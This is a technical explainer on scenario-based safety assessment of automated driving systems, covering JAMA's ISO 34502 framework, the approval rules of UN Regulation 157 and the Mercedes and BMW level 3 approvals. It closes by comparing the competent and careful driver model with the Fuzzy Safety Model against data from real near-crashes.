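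Someone working from crash records might never have thought of this test. A police report of a car hitting a motorcycle is unlikely to mention that a lorry's echo had hidden the motorcycle from the car's radar.

The rule that one cause can stand in for another is less convincing for learned detectors. Rain and road spray might weaken a lidar signal by the same amount but scatter the remaining points differently, and a neural network could handle one pattern and fail on the other.

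JAMA then adds perception disturbances to the traffic scenarios. The vehicle must still avoid the collision when one sensor performs poorly, and it passes if its other sensors compensate.

For vehicle control, JAMA regards a vehicle as controllable while the forces on it use no more than 75% of its tyres' grip. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.75, the limit is about 0.56 g. A bend built to Japanese highway standards uses 0.11 g at 100 km/h, which leaves 0.45 g for wind, bumps and evasive manoeuvres. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.3, only about 0.12 g remains. These disturbances can occur together, so engineers have to test combinations, such as a crosswind on a wet bend.

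### One cut-in at three levels of detail

A catalogue describes each situation at three levels. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario adds parameters and their ranges, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so that testers can run it in a simulator or on a test track. In the table below, the logical ranges come from an illustrative entry in JAMA's framework, and the concrete values are invented.

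| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | The ADS vehicle keeps its lane on a plain stretch of highway, and a car from the next lane moves in ahead of it |
| Logical | Both speeds 40–130 km/h; time to collision 1–3 s; lane change lasting 1–5 s; the other car's acceleration −9 to 9 m/s² |
| Concrete | ADS vehicle at 100 km/h, other car at 70 km/h, gap 20 m, lateral speed 1.2 m/s |

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or path. In the concrete case, the ADS vehicle is closing at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, so the TTC is 20 / 8.3 = 2.4 seconds. The other car needs 2.9 seconds to move across a lane 3.5 metres wide. If neither vehicle reacts, they will collide before the lane change is complete.

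For this one entry, JAMA's steps give ten speeds for each vehicle, three values of TTC, five durations and 19 accelerations, or 28,500 combinations. The other car starts out slower in only 45 of the 100 pairs of speeds, which leaves 12,825 combinations. Smaller steps or another parameter would multiply the total, so engineers usually run a sample.

Some of these combinations are also unrealistic. For example, a car that crosses a 3.5-metre lane in one second averages 3.5 metres per second sideways, but elsewhere in the framework JAMA uses recorded traffic to set the highest lateral speed in a cut-in at 1.8 metres per second.

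### Where "reasonably foreseeable" ends

The UN's vehicle forum set the principle that automated vehicles should not cause injuries or deaths that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An event is reasonably foreseeable if it is likely enough to be expected on the road, and preventable if a competent and careful driver could have avoided it.

To find the foreseeable range for cut-ins, JAMA uses recordings from instrumented cars and fixed cameras. Software finds each case where a slower car moves in from the next lane no more than 100 metres ahead, with nothing in between. For each case, it extracts both cars' initial speeds, the gap and the highest lateral speed. JAMA's example is based on the work in *Defining Reasonably Foreseeable Parameter Ranges Using Real-World Traffic Data* (Nakamura, Muslim and colleagues, 2022). *Cut-Out Scenario Generation With Reasonability Foreseeable Parameter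 Range From Real Highway Dataset* (Muslim, Endo and colleagues, 2023) does the same for cut-outs.

JAMA next estimates how often each combination of values occurs. The gap and the difference in speed are correlated, so JAMA estimates their frequencies jointly. Treating them as independent could make combinations that drivers avoid look common. Lateral speed shows little correlation with the other values, so JAMA estimates it separately and multiplies the results. Combinations above a threshold frequency count as reasonably foreseeable. JAMA would base the threshold on considerations such as social acceptability, but leaves the number for others to set.

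In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2022), of the Dutch institute TNO, set numerical limits on which scenarios count as reasonably foreseeable. They fitted probability curves to 63 hours of driving data and chose limits such that a driver would have a 1% chance per hour of meeting a scenario outside them. A cut-in closer than 0.81 metres fell outside the limits, as did a car ahead braking harder than 5.47 m/s².

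The researchers acknowledge that they used 1% because the dataset was small, and they suggest a much lower figure for large-scale deployment. At 1% per hour, 10,000 cars each driving an hour a day would meet about 100 such "unforeseeable" scenarios every day. The limits are also uncertain. Less than one event beyond a 1% limit is expected in 63 hours, so the shape of the fitted curve largely determines where the limit falls.

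A threshold based on frequency also does not account for severity, so a rare scenario that kills several people is treated the same as an equally rare one that dents a bumper. A limit on a single parameter does not reliably indicate danger either. A car that cuts in very close while pulling away is less of a threat than one that cuts in 15 metres ahead while travelling 60 km/h slower than the vehicle behind, because the second leaves less than a second to react.

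The threshold for calling an event foreseeable affects who passes. JAMA classifies events by whether they are foreseeable and preventable, and evaluates only those that are both. Developers should learn from a collision that was preventable but unforeseeable, but it does not count as a failure under the safety principle. A manufacturer therefore benefits from a narrow definition of foreseeable, which is a good reason for a regulator to set the threshold.

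### Starting from causes or from records

JAMA contrasts its approach with that of PEGASUS, a German project that sorted recorded traffic and accidents into scenarios. JAMA objects that coverage under this approach depends on the amount of data collected, and that public driving data consist mainly of images and vehicle paths, which often do not show why a sensor failed. TNO (2024) offers another database of this kind, StreetWise, with statistics on how often scenarios occur and how complete the set is.

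Records nevertheless show how often things happen, which reasoning about causes cannot. They can also correct engineers' assumptions. JAMA took a minimum curve radius of 380 metres for highways with a 100 km/h limit from Japanese road design rules, but map data then showed many places around Tokyo with that limit and a radius below 100 metres. Taking a bend with a 100-metre radius at 100 km/h would require nearly 0.8 g of lateral acceleration, well above JAMA's limit for control on a dry road. Testing an ADS only on bends that follow the design rules might not have shown whether it slows down in time for sharper ones.

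JAMA derives the classes by reasoning, takes the ranges from traffic data, and then checks the classes against crash records from three countries.

| Crash data | What JAMA compared | Covered by its traffic scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7,567 accidents on controlled-access highways | 6,787 accidents, or about 90% |
| United States | 16 types of pre-crash situation on highways | 6 types |
| Japan | About a million scenes from two-vehicle accidents | 99.89% |

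The Japanese figure is the least informative of the three. JAMA counted only collisions between vehicles, and it scored a scene as uncovered only when there was too little detail to classify it. Its classes are so broad that almost any collision between two vehicles fits one of them. The records also do not distinguish merges and branches, so they cannot be used to test that part of the table.

Of the 780 German accidents outside the catalogue, 49 involved features of German roads that JAMA's Japanese road data lacked. (JAMA prints this share as 0.006%, but 49 of 7,567 is about 0.65%.) Most of the other 731 involved illegal behaviour, such as driving the wrong way, or obstacles and animals on the road. JAMA says many of these are hard for an ADS to prevent and calls for better enforcement of traffic law as well as technical measures. It gives a similar explanation for the ten missing American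 types.

That explanation is only partly convincing. It is foreseeable that deer will sometimes run onto a motorway, even if nobody can predict when, and a vehicle that brakes promptly could avoid some of them. JAMA's own criteria also require foreseeable scenarios to account for typical violations by other road users. Whether a collision is preventable depends on speeds and distances, so it seems premature to rule out a whole class of scenarios before testing any speeds or distances.

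Crash records from human drivers also cannot show whether the perception class is complete, because they don't include failures that only sensors have, such as a radar losing a motorcycle beside a lorry. For this class, a developer has to rely on sensor physics and on the failures of automated vehicles.

### What the standard leaves out, and the move to city streets

ISO 34502 does not address misuse, the human-machine interface or cybersecurity. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. The scopes sometimes overlap. For example, if someone puts stickers on a traffic sign to fool a camera, identifying the attack is a cybersecurity task, but ISO also expects the safety analysis to check whether the ADS can withstand it.

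Excluding the human-machine interface matters particularly on highways, where some systems hand control back to a person. An ADS could handle every cut-in scenario in the catalogue and still be dangerous if its driver does not notice a request to take over, so a manufacturer needs separate evidence that drivers notice these requests.

Later work in Japan has mainly aimed to move beyond the restriction to limited-access highways. SAKURA began expanding to urban roads in 2021, according to METI (2021). JAMA added ordinary roads to its framework in January 2023, including intersections and oncoming traffic. The March 2026 version added scenarios for pedestrians and an approach to cyclists. Since fiscal 2023, SAKURA has worked with two other projects, AD-URBAN and the simulation platform DIVP, using JAMA's guideline as an input (Inoue, 2024, *ADS Safety Assurance Initiative in Japan*).

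Japan wants driverless services in more than 100 places by 2027, partly because public transport is short of drivers, and this gives the work a deadline. Kitajima, who manages research on automated driving safety at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, says SAKURA is preparing logical and concrete urban scenarios from traffic data for the 58 vehicle patterns and eight pedestrian patterns. This takes longer than naming the patterns did. Each pattern needs its own recordings, because a range measured on a highway is little help in estimating how fast a cyclist enters a junction.

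JAMA also checked its pedestrian patterns against accident classifications, including Japan's, and found two Japanese accident types that did not fit, both involving reversing vehicles. It excluded them because all of those accidents had happened off public roads, for example in car parks. A developer of automated valet parking, which the EU's rules cover, would have to include them.

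## UN Regulation 157: the approval rules for automated lane keeping

A catalogue built under ISO 34502 contains highway situations that an ADS should handle, but an authority still has to decide which ones to test and what counts as a pass. UN Regulation 157 sets those rules for systems that drive a car along a motorway while the driver looks away. The driver can read email or watch a film on the car's screen, but must take over when the system signals. The system may be used only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier or other separation between the two directions of traffic, which excludes junctions and most oncoming traffic.

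### From traffic jams to 130 km/h

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the regulation in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. The early text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2022), covers only passenger cars at up to 60 km/h and forbids the system to cross a lane marking, so the system is useful mainly in traffic jams.

The United Nations' revised *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which took effect on 4 January 2023, raises the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allows lane changes. By then the scope also included vans, buses and lorries, although only cars and light vans may change lanes for ordinary reasons such as overtaking. Any system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach a safer stopping place if the driver does not respond, because stopping in its own lane is much more dangerous on a fast motorway than in a traffic jam.

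Until 1 September 2027, countries that apply the regulation must continue to accept approvals under the early text that were first issued before September 2023.

### How the car has to drive

The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it must obey the traffic law of the country it is in. The approval form lists the countries whose traffic laws the manufacturer says the system meets.

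The regulation sets numerical requirements for some situations. At speeds up to 60 km/h, for example, the minimum distance to the vehicle ahead is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap that increases with speed.

| Speed | Cars and light vans | Buses and heavier lorries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s, or 6.7 m | 1.6 s, or 8.9 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s, or 15.6 m | 2.0 s, or 22.2 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s, or 26.7 m | 2.4 s, or 40.0 m |

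Above 60 km/h, national rules on following distance apply instead.

A system that drives at up to 60 km/h must have sensors that reliably recognise a road user at least 46 metres ahead. For a system that drives at up to 130 km/h, the minimum is 150 metres. These distances assume that the car brakes at 5 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 130 km/h needs about 130 metres to stop, which leaves 20 metres, or roughly half a second, to recognise the obstacle and start braking. At 60 km/h, it has about 1.1 seconds. The assumption fails on a slippery road or in poor visibility, so the system must lower its top speed in those conditions.

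For cut-ins, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision (TTC) exceeds

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where *v* is the difference in speed. Testers measure the TTC when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The first term gives the car enough distance to lose the speed difference by braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows 0.35 seconds before the braking starts. The rule applies only if the other car is slower, holds its speed, and has been moving sideways in plain view for at least 0.72 seconds.

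The rule can be applied to the concrete cut-in from the ISO 34502 example. The ADS vehicle travels at 100 km/h, and a car 20 metres ahead, travelling at 70 km/h, moves sideways into its lane at 1.2 metres per second. The speed difference is 8.3 metres per second, so the TTC threshold is about 1.04 seconds. If the other car is 1.8 metres wide and starts from the middle of its lane, its wheel reaches the measuring point after about a second. By then the TTC has fallen from 2.4 to 1.4 seconds, which is still above the threshold, so the ADS vehicle must avoid the collision. If the gap had been 15 metres, the TTC at that point would have been about 0.8 seconds, and the rule would not have required the ADS vehicle to avoid the collision.

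In conditions that the numerical requirements do not cover, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, and Annex 3 provides two driver models as guidance. The system must not switch itself off because a crash is unavoidable. Without that rule, the system could hand control to the driver a moment before impact, and the manufacturer could blame the driver for the crash.

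### Handing control back

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". For an event that the system knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit on its route, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For roadworks, bad weather or other surprises, the system must ask as soon as it detects them. The request then follows a timetable:

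- **At the start:** The system shows a visual signal and adds a sound or a vibration. Any film or email on the car's screen disappears.
- **Within 4 seconds:** The warning becomes more urgent and must include a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel.
- **After at least 10 seconds:** If the driver still has not responded, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It may start earlier only after a severe failure.
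- **After stopping:** The car stays where it is until someone drives it away, and the driver cannot use the system again until the next engine start.

A car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds a driver has to respond to a takeover request, but its sensors are only required to detect objects up to 150 metres ahead. It could reach an obstacle at the edge of that range in just over four seconds, so a takeover request cannot replace emergency braking. If a pale trailer is blocking the lane, the car has to detect it and stop by itself. The driver is a fallback for problems that allow more time, such as worsening weather or the end of the motorway.

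The fallback works only if the driver is awake and in the seat. The system must ask the driver to take over if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver and must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds of starting the warning. If a manufacturer used all these limits in full, a driver who fell asleep at 130 km/h would travel about 2 kilometres before the car began to stop.

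A driver can count as available without being attentive, since someone absorbed in a film still blinks and moves normally. When the driver takes hold of the wheel after a request to take over, the system must therefore check that the driver is attentive, for instance that they are looking at the road, before it hands over control. It also must not switch to a lesser assistance mode that continues to steer, because the driver might think the car was still driving itself.

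These checks do not establish how quickly drivers absorbed in another activity regain awareness of the traffic. The manufacturer must provide evidence for the signs it uses to judge whether a driver is available, but the regulation mentions tests with ordinary users only as one possible form of validation. Two approved cars could therefore differ a good deal in how much evidence there is about how quickly their drivers regain awareness.

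Each car must also carry a data recorder. It logs when the system was switched on or off and how, each takeover request and its cause, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures. Each entry has a timestamp accurate to one second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version in use. The required data do not include camera images or lists of detected objects. After a collision with the trailer, investigators could establish that the system was driving and whether it had issued a takeover request, but would need other records to find out why it failed to detect the trailer.

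### The audit, the track and the road

The authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, assesses the system in three ways.

Under Annex 4, the approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety concept and the processes behind it. The manufacturer describes the system and its limits, analyses hazards that arise with and without system faults, and explains how it chose its scenarios and tests. It must show that the system adds no risk compared with a manually driven vehicle, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so unusually good distance keeping cannot offset poor handling of cut-ins. But the regulation sets no numerical target, and the auditors check only a selection of the hazards. The most sensitive analyses remain at the company, where the auditors can inspect them.

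The authority also simulates a fault in at least one component to see how the system reacts. It does not test several faults at once, so it relies on the manufacturer's analysis for those cases.

Annex 5 covers tests on a closed track. The car has to stop for a stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian, follow a vehicle that brakes hard, and handle vehicles that cut in. In another test, the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals an obstacle. The car must also not brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover. The authority includes cases that gentle braking cannot resolve, and cases in which a collision is unavoidable, to check that the system keeps responding. For the unavoidable cases, the authority may accept documents instead of a test.

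Annex 6 adds a drive on public roads, for which the early text had no separate annex. The car must meet a list of ordinary events, including merging vehicles, changes of speed limit and at least ten approaches to stop-and-go traffic. The drive includes at least five hours in heavy congestion and, for systems that also work in free-flowing traffic, ten hours in those conditions. It can end after 16 hours if all the compulsory events have occurred. By the zero-event formula, 16 hours without a dangerous error would show with 95% confidence only that such errors happen less than about once in five hours. The drive can expose clumsy behaviour, such as braking for no reason, but it provides almost no evidence about serious accidents.

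Manufacturers may use simulation for situations that are hard to stage if they show that its results match those of physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the track tests or the road drive, so most of the evidence about rare events has to come from the audit, the part of the approval process that depends most on the auditors' judgement.

### Who chooses the test values

The manufacturer declares the limits within which the system works, and the authority then chooses the speeds, distances, targets and bends for each track test. The authority records these values so that others can repeat the tests. It also chooses the routes and times for the road drive.

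The regulation presents this arrangement as provisional, until countries agree on specific test provisions. It also explains that fixed values are unnecessary because the requirements apply to every combination of values within the system's limits, so a tester can work out the correct result for any of them. The cut-in formula, for example, gives a result for any pair of speeds. Open values also prevent a manufacturer from tuning its software to a few published cases and neglecting the rest.

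The disadvantage is that one authority can test the same car more severely than another. The regulation does not set a number of repetitions for most track tests, and a system that misses a motorcycle one time in ten would usually pass a single run. Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a lenient authority's decision also affects roads in other countries. Annex 5 includes guidance on grading the difficulty of a test, but authorities do not have to use it.

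### Two manufacturers, one country

Mercedes-Benz was the first company to meet the regulation's requirements for a level 3 system, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mercedes-Benz meets legal requirements of UN-R157 for Level 3 system*. The German authority, the KBA, approved its Drive Pilot in December 2021 for up to 60 km/h. At the time, Mercedes counted more than 13,100 kilometres of suitable German motorway (DW, *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design*). Three years later, the KBA extended the approval to 95 km/h after tests by the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, according to its announcement *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024). BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024, and no other manufacturer offered level 3 driving in Germany, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*.

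| Car | Top speed in level 3 | On sale in Germany | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes S-Class | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | From 2022 | Dropped from the revised model |
| Mercedes EQS | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | From 2022 | Unclear |
| BMW 7 Series | 60 km/h | From March 2024 | Dropped from the revised model |

Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026) confirmed in November that the revised S-Class and 7 Series no longer have the option. Reports differ on the EQS. EVMagz expected the updated car to lose Drive Pilot during 2026, while Milwaukee Sun's *Mercedes gets approval for assisted driving on city streets* reported in late November that the system was still on offer. Mercedes also sold a version in California and Nevada, but Regulation 157 does not apply there.

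Both companies gave commercial reasons for withdrawing. BMW charged €6,000 for an option that needed costly lidar sensors and worked only in slow motorway traffic. BMWBlog noted that it also did not work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C. A Mercedes spokesman told reporters that customers got little benefit from Drive Pilot and that a more useful system would follow in two or three years (Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*).

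BMW and Mercedes now concentrate on systems that the driver has to supervise. BMW's version costs €1,450, allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h and is certified for 60 countries (electrive, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, 2026). In November 2026 the KBA approved a Mercedes system that also handles city streets, under a separate UN regulation for driver assistance (Ashby, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*, 2026). Many buyers probably prefer a cheaper system that works almost everywhere to one that lets them look away in a traffic jam.

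The speed limit in the regulation does not explain the withdrawal. The limit had been 130 km/h for almost two years when Mercedes received its approval for 95 km/h. Mercedes still plans a level 3 system for about 130 km/h, and WardsAuto reports that the main addition to its current hardware would be fully redundant steering, braking and power supply. The requirements may have contributed to the cost, but a car that lets its driver look away would need backup systems under any sensible rules, so the sales record does not show how much of the cost came from the regulation.

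The approvals show that a manufacturer can meet the requirements with a production car and later extend an approval to a higher speed, but they provide very little evidence about safety. If 5,000 cars each used the system for an hour a week at 60 km/h, they would need about 28 years to cover the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test would require. Even that distance would probably be too short, because their benchmark includes roads far more dangerous than a congested motorway.

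The provisions for speeds above 95 km/h have not yet been tried in these cars. Both manufacturers sold the versions approved under Regulation 157 only in Germany, so their experience does not show whether another country's authority would have chosen equally difficult tests.

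## Reference drivers: deciding which collisions must be avoided

UN Regulation 157 requires an automated driving system (ADS) to avoid every collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so applying it requires a definition of "preventable". If a car swerves into the lane five metres ahead while travelling 60 km/h slower, the vehicle behind has 0.3 seconds before impact, which is too little time for any brakes to prevent the collision. The definition has to excuse collisions like this one, because otherwise no vehicle could be approved. But it can't excuse every collision that another driver starts, because then vehicles that hardly brake would be approved too.

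Lawmakers have used both formulas and reference drivers to define which collisions an ADS must avoid. The formulas are used to calculate what a vehicle with good brakes and fast electronics can avoid. A reference driver is a mathematical model of a competent and careful human. If the model avoids a collision in simulation, the ADS must avoid it too. This idea dates from the drafting of Regulation 157, when, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum's experts received a proposal to derive performance criteria from a driver model's responses.

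### A formula for cut-ins

The European Commission included a formula in the 2022 text of its regulation on fully automated vehicles. When another road user cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision (TTC) exceeds

*v* / (2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2,

where *v* is the difference in speed, *β* the vehicle's maximum deceleration, *ρ* the time it needs to start emergency braking, and *τ* the time the brakes take to reach full force. The TTC is the value at the moment when the other road user is 30 centimetres into the lane.

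The formula follows from how far the gap shrinks before the two speeds match. For *ρ* seconds the vehicle does not slow down, so the gap shrinks by *v* × *ρ*. Full braking then reduces the speed difference evenly to zero in *v*/*β* seconds. The average difference over that time is *v*/2, so the gap shrinks by *v*²/(2*β*). But brakes do not reach full force instantly. If the force grows evenly over *τ* seconds, the vehicle loses only half as much speed in that time as it would under full braking. The effect is almost the same as full braking that starts *τ*/2 seconds later, which costs another *v* × *τ*/2. Adding the three distances and dividing by *v* gives the formula. (The exact distance is shorter by *βτ*²/24, or about 2 centimetres for an ordinary vehicle.)

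For an ordinary vehicle, the Commission sets *β* at 6 m/s², *ρ* at 0.1 seconds and *τ* at 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the threshold is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 27 metres.

| Rule | Deceleration | Allowance for delay | Threshold at 60 km/h difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ordinary vehicle | 6 m/s² | 0.25 s | 1.64 s |
| EU, standing or unbelted passengers | 2.4 m/s² | 0.16 s | 3.63 s |
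| UN Regulation 157 | 6 m/s² | 0.35 s | 1.74 s |

Regulation 157 allows 0.35 seconds, a tenth of a second more than the EU rule, but does not divide this time into a delay and a build-up of braking force. The extra time amounts to 1.7 metres at this speed. The lower deceleration for standing passengers makes a much larger difference. An automated bus with standing passengers would not have to avoid hitting a car that cuts in 50 metres ahead, because braking hard enough might throw them to the floor. For pedestrians and cyclists, the Commission keeps 6 m/s² even when passengers are standing.

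These delays are far too short for a human. In its rule for turning across traffic, the Commission assumes drivers with right of way need 1.5 seconds to react. The cut-in formula describes a machine that is already tracking the other vehicle and only has to apply the brakes.

Both rules add a visibility condition. The EU rule requires the other road user to have been visible for 0.72 seconds before the cut-in, while Regulation 157 requires its sideways movement to have been visible for that long. A car 1.8 metres wide that starts from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane reaches the measuring point after moving 1.15 metres sideways. If its sideways speed is above 1.6 metres per second, it gets there in less than 0.72 seconds and the formula in Regulation 157 does not apply. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) found lateral speeds of up to 1.8 metres per second in recorded cut-ins,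 so the formula does not cover some foreseeable cut-ins.

The Commission also wants its thresholds met in all environmental conditions. Taken literally, this would keep vehicles off slippery roads. A vehicle right at the threshold has to brake at 6 m/s² at any speed, but a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3 allows only about 3 m/s². A manufacturer may use other parameters if it documents its assumptions, shows that they leave no unreasonable risk, and supports them with data from vehicles in service.

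For people crossing the road, the Commission sets fixed limits instead of a formula. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian walking at up to 5 km/h and an unobstructed cyclist riding at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person until the last moment, the vehicle only has to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

### The competent and careful driver

Annex 3 of Regulation 157, as published by UNECE (the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum), contains two driver models for three situations: a cut-in, a cut-out that reveals a slower vehicle, and sudden braking by the vehicle ahead. JAMA's framework explains some of the background to the older one, which researchers call the competent and careful driver model. In a cut-in, the simulated driver goes through these steps:

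1. **Risk perception:** The driver ignores a car in the next lane while its centre stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of that lane, because ordinary drivers wander that much. Once the car goes further, the driver needs 0.4 seconds to recognise a cut-in.
2. **Reaction delay:** Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts. The driver brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds.
3. **Braking ramp:** The deceleration rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², and stays there.

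The model driver never steers. If the simulation ends without a collision, the scenario counts as preventable. UNECE expects that an ADS may be able to avoid some collisions that the model driver cannot, but the boundary does not require this.

### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) developed the second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), to represent a driver who anticipates trouble. Fuzzy logic replaces a yes-or-no judgement with a score between 0 and 1, so the simulated driver can brake gently for a small risk and harder for a large one.

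The model first checks whether the other car could get in the way. It divides the lateral distance between the two vehicles by the other car's lateral speed to get the time the other car would take to close the gap. If that is less than the time the ADS vehicle needs to pass the other car completely, plus 0.1 seconds, the model calculates two scores.

The proactive score allows for the possibility that the other car will brake hard. Let *v* be the speed of the ADS vehicle and *u* the speed of the other car. The model calculates a safe and an unsafe distance:

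*d*(safe) = 0.75*v* + *v*²/(2 × 4) − *u*²/(2 × 7) + 2

*d*(unsafe) = 0.75*v* + *v*²/(2 × 6) − *u*²/(2 × 7)

The first term is the distance travelled during a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, the second is the distance the ADS vehicle needs to stop, and the third is the distance the other car would cover while braking at 7 m/s². The safe distance assumes that the ADS vehicle brakes comfortably at 4 m/s², and the unsafe distance assumes that it brakes as hard as it can, at 6 m/s². The model subtracts a 2-metre margin from the gap, then scores the result 0 if it is above the safe distance, 1 if it is below the unsafe distance, and proportionally if it is in between.

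The critical score instead assumes that the other car keeps its speed. It rises above 0 when comfortable braking would no longer be enough to prevent a collision. While it is 0, the simulated driver brakes at 4 m/s² multiplied by the proactive score. As it rises, braking increases from 4 towards 6 m/s². Braking starts 0.75 seconds after the model identifies a risk. The JRC has published the code, so others can check how the model classifies a scenario.

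### One cut-in, two drivers

The concrete cut-in from the earlier sections (100 km/h against 70 km/h, a 20-metre gap, 1.2 metres per second sideways) shows how much the two models differ. Both vehicles are 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long and start in the middle of their lanes.

| | Competent and careful driver | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a risk | 0.71 s after the car starts to move over | Immediately |
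| Starts braking | After 1.46 s | After 0.75 s |
| Gap when braking starts | 7.8 m | 13.8 m |
| Distance needed to match speeds | 7.0 m | 10.0 m or less |
| Smallest remaining gap | 0.9 m | At least 3.8 m |

The FSM starts with comfortable braking of 4 m/s² because the proactive score is 1 and the critical score is 0. It starts braking 0.7 seconds earlier than the competent and careful driver, so it keeps the larger gap even though its maximum deceleration is lower.

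Both models avoid this collision, so it is preventable under either one. If the starting gap is 18 metres, the competent and careful driver hits the other car at a speed difference of about 15 km/h, while the FSM still avoids it with comfortable braking. The cut-in is therefore unpreventable under the first model but preventable under the second, and UNECE allows guidance from either.

In this case, the binding formula in Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid the collision whenever the starting gap exceeds 16.7 metres. The competent and careful driver model needs at least 19.1 metres, so the formula is stricter than the model, but only for fairly quick cut-ins. If the other car moves over at less than about 0.8 metres per second, the model driver has more time and can avoid collisions that the formula does not require the system to avoid. The driver models matter most where the formula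 does not apply, for example when the other car brakes while cutting in.

### How the models compare with real drivers

In *Method development for evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Kristiansson (2022) ran both models through 3,060 simulated cut-ins in a motorway traffic jam. The competent and careful driver crashed more than twice as often as the FSM. Most of its impacts occurred at close to the initial speed, which suggests that it had often barely begun to brake. Kristiansson chose difficult parameter values and weighted every combination equally, so the ratio does not show how often the models would disagree in ordinary traffic. It also does not show which model is closer to a human driver.

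Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, replayed 38 real near-crashes from an American study that put cameras and radar in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each one, another car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked and avoided a collision. The researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements from the video, removed the volunteer's braking, and let the car continue at constant speed until one of the benchmark models braked. They also ran each event with no braking at all, and 24 ended in a collision while 14 did not.

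| | Competent and careful driver | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the volunteer (median) | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked later than the volunteer | 27 of 34 | 10 of 38 |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

The competent and careful driver model crashed in three of the 24 events that required action, all with the other car moving sideways quickly. The model waits until the car has drifted 0.375 metres and then takes 1.15 seconds to respond, whether the car is edging over or swerving. The volunteers braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63% of the events, compared with 35% for the model.

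The FSM had the opposite problem. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the volunteer did, and in one it reacted to a car still two lanes away. This happened because its sideways check counts any drift that would eventually make the paths cross. Suppose the ADS vehicle is again travelling at 100 km/h, and a car 70 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling at 70 km/h, drifts towards it at 0.2 metres per second. The model would brake at about 2.8 m/s², although after a second the car has moved only 20 centimetres sideways and may well drift back.

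A model that reacts too early can change which collisions must be avoided, even if it never drives a car. Suppose another driver wobbles within their lane and suddenly cuts in two seconds later. The FSM avoids the collision because it has already slowed down for the wobble, but a careful human might have ignored the wobble and crashed. Olleja and colleagues argue that the pass mark would then be stricter than the human standard it is supposed to represent. A regulator could still choose a stricter standard, but would have to justify it on other grounds.

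The sample is small, and three collisions in 24 events are compatible with an underlying rate from about 3% to 32%. The selection also favours the volunteers, because near-crashes are by definition events in which the driver avoided a crash. Only three of the 685 events in the initial search were crashes, so this bias is probably minor, but the researchers also left out drivers who were distracted and drivers who steered away. Other features bias the sample against the volunteers. Two-thirds of them were under 35, and drivers who slowed down early enough to avoid braking hard may never have entered the database. Olleja and colleagues think their volunteers were about average or somewhat worse. If so, late braking is a serious defect in a model of a supposedly competent and careful driver, and there seems to be little reason to keep the model in the regulation unchanged.

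The JRC's own evidence is more favourable to the FSM. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, compared it with three other models on drone recordings of everyday motorway driving and found it the most suitable for separating preventable from unpreventable scenarios. The result led to the proposal to add the FSM to Regulation 157. However, the recordings contain few emergencies, and the researchers had designed the FSM themselves. They too saw it react to cars that never left their lane.

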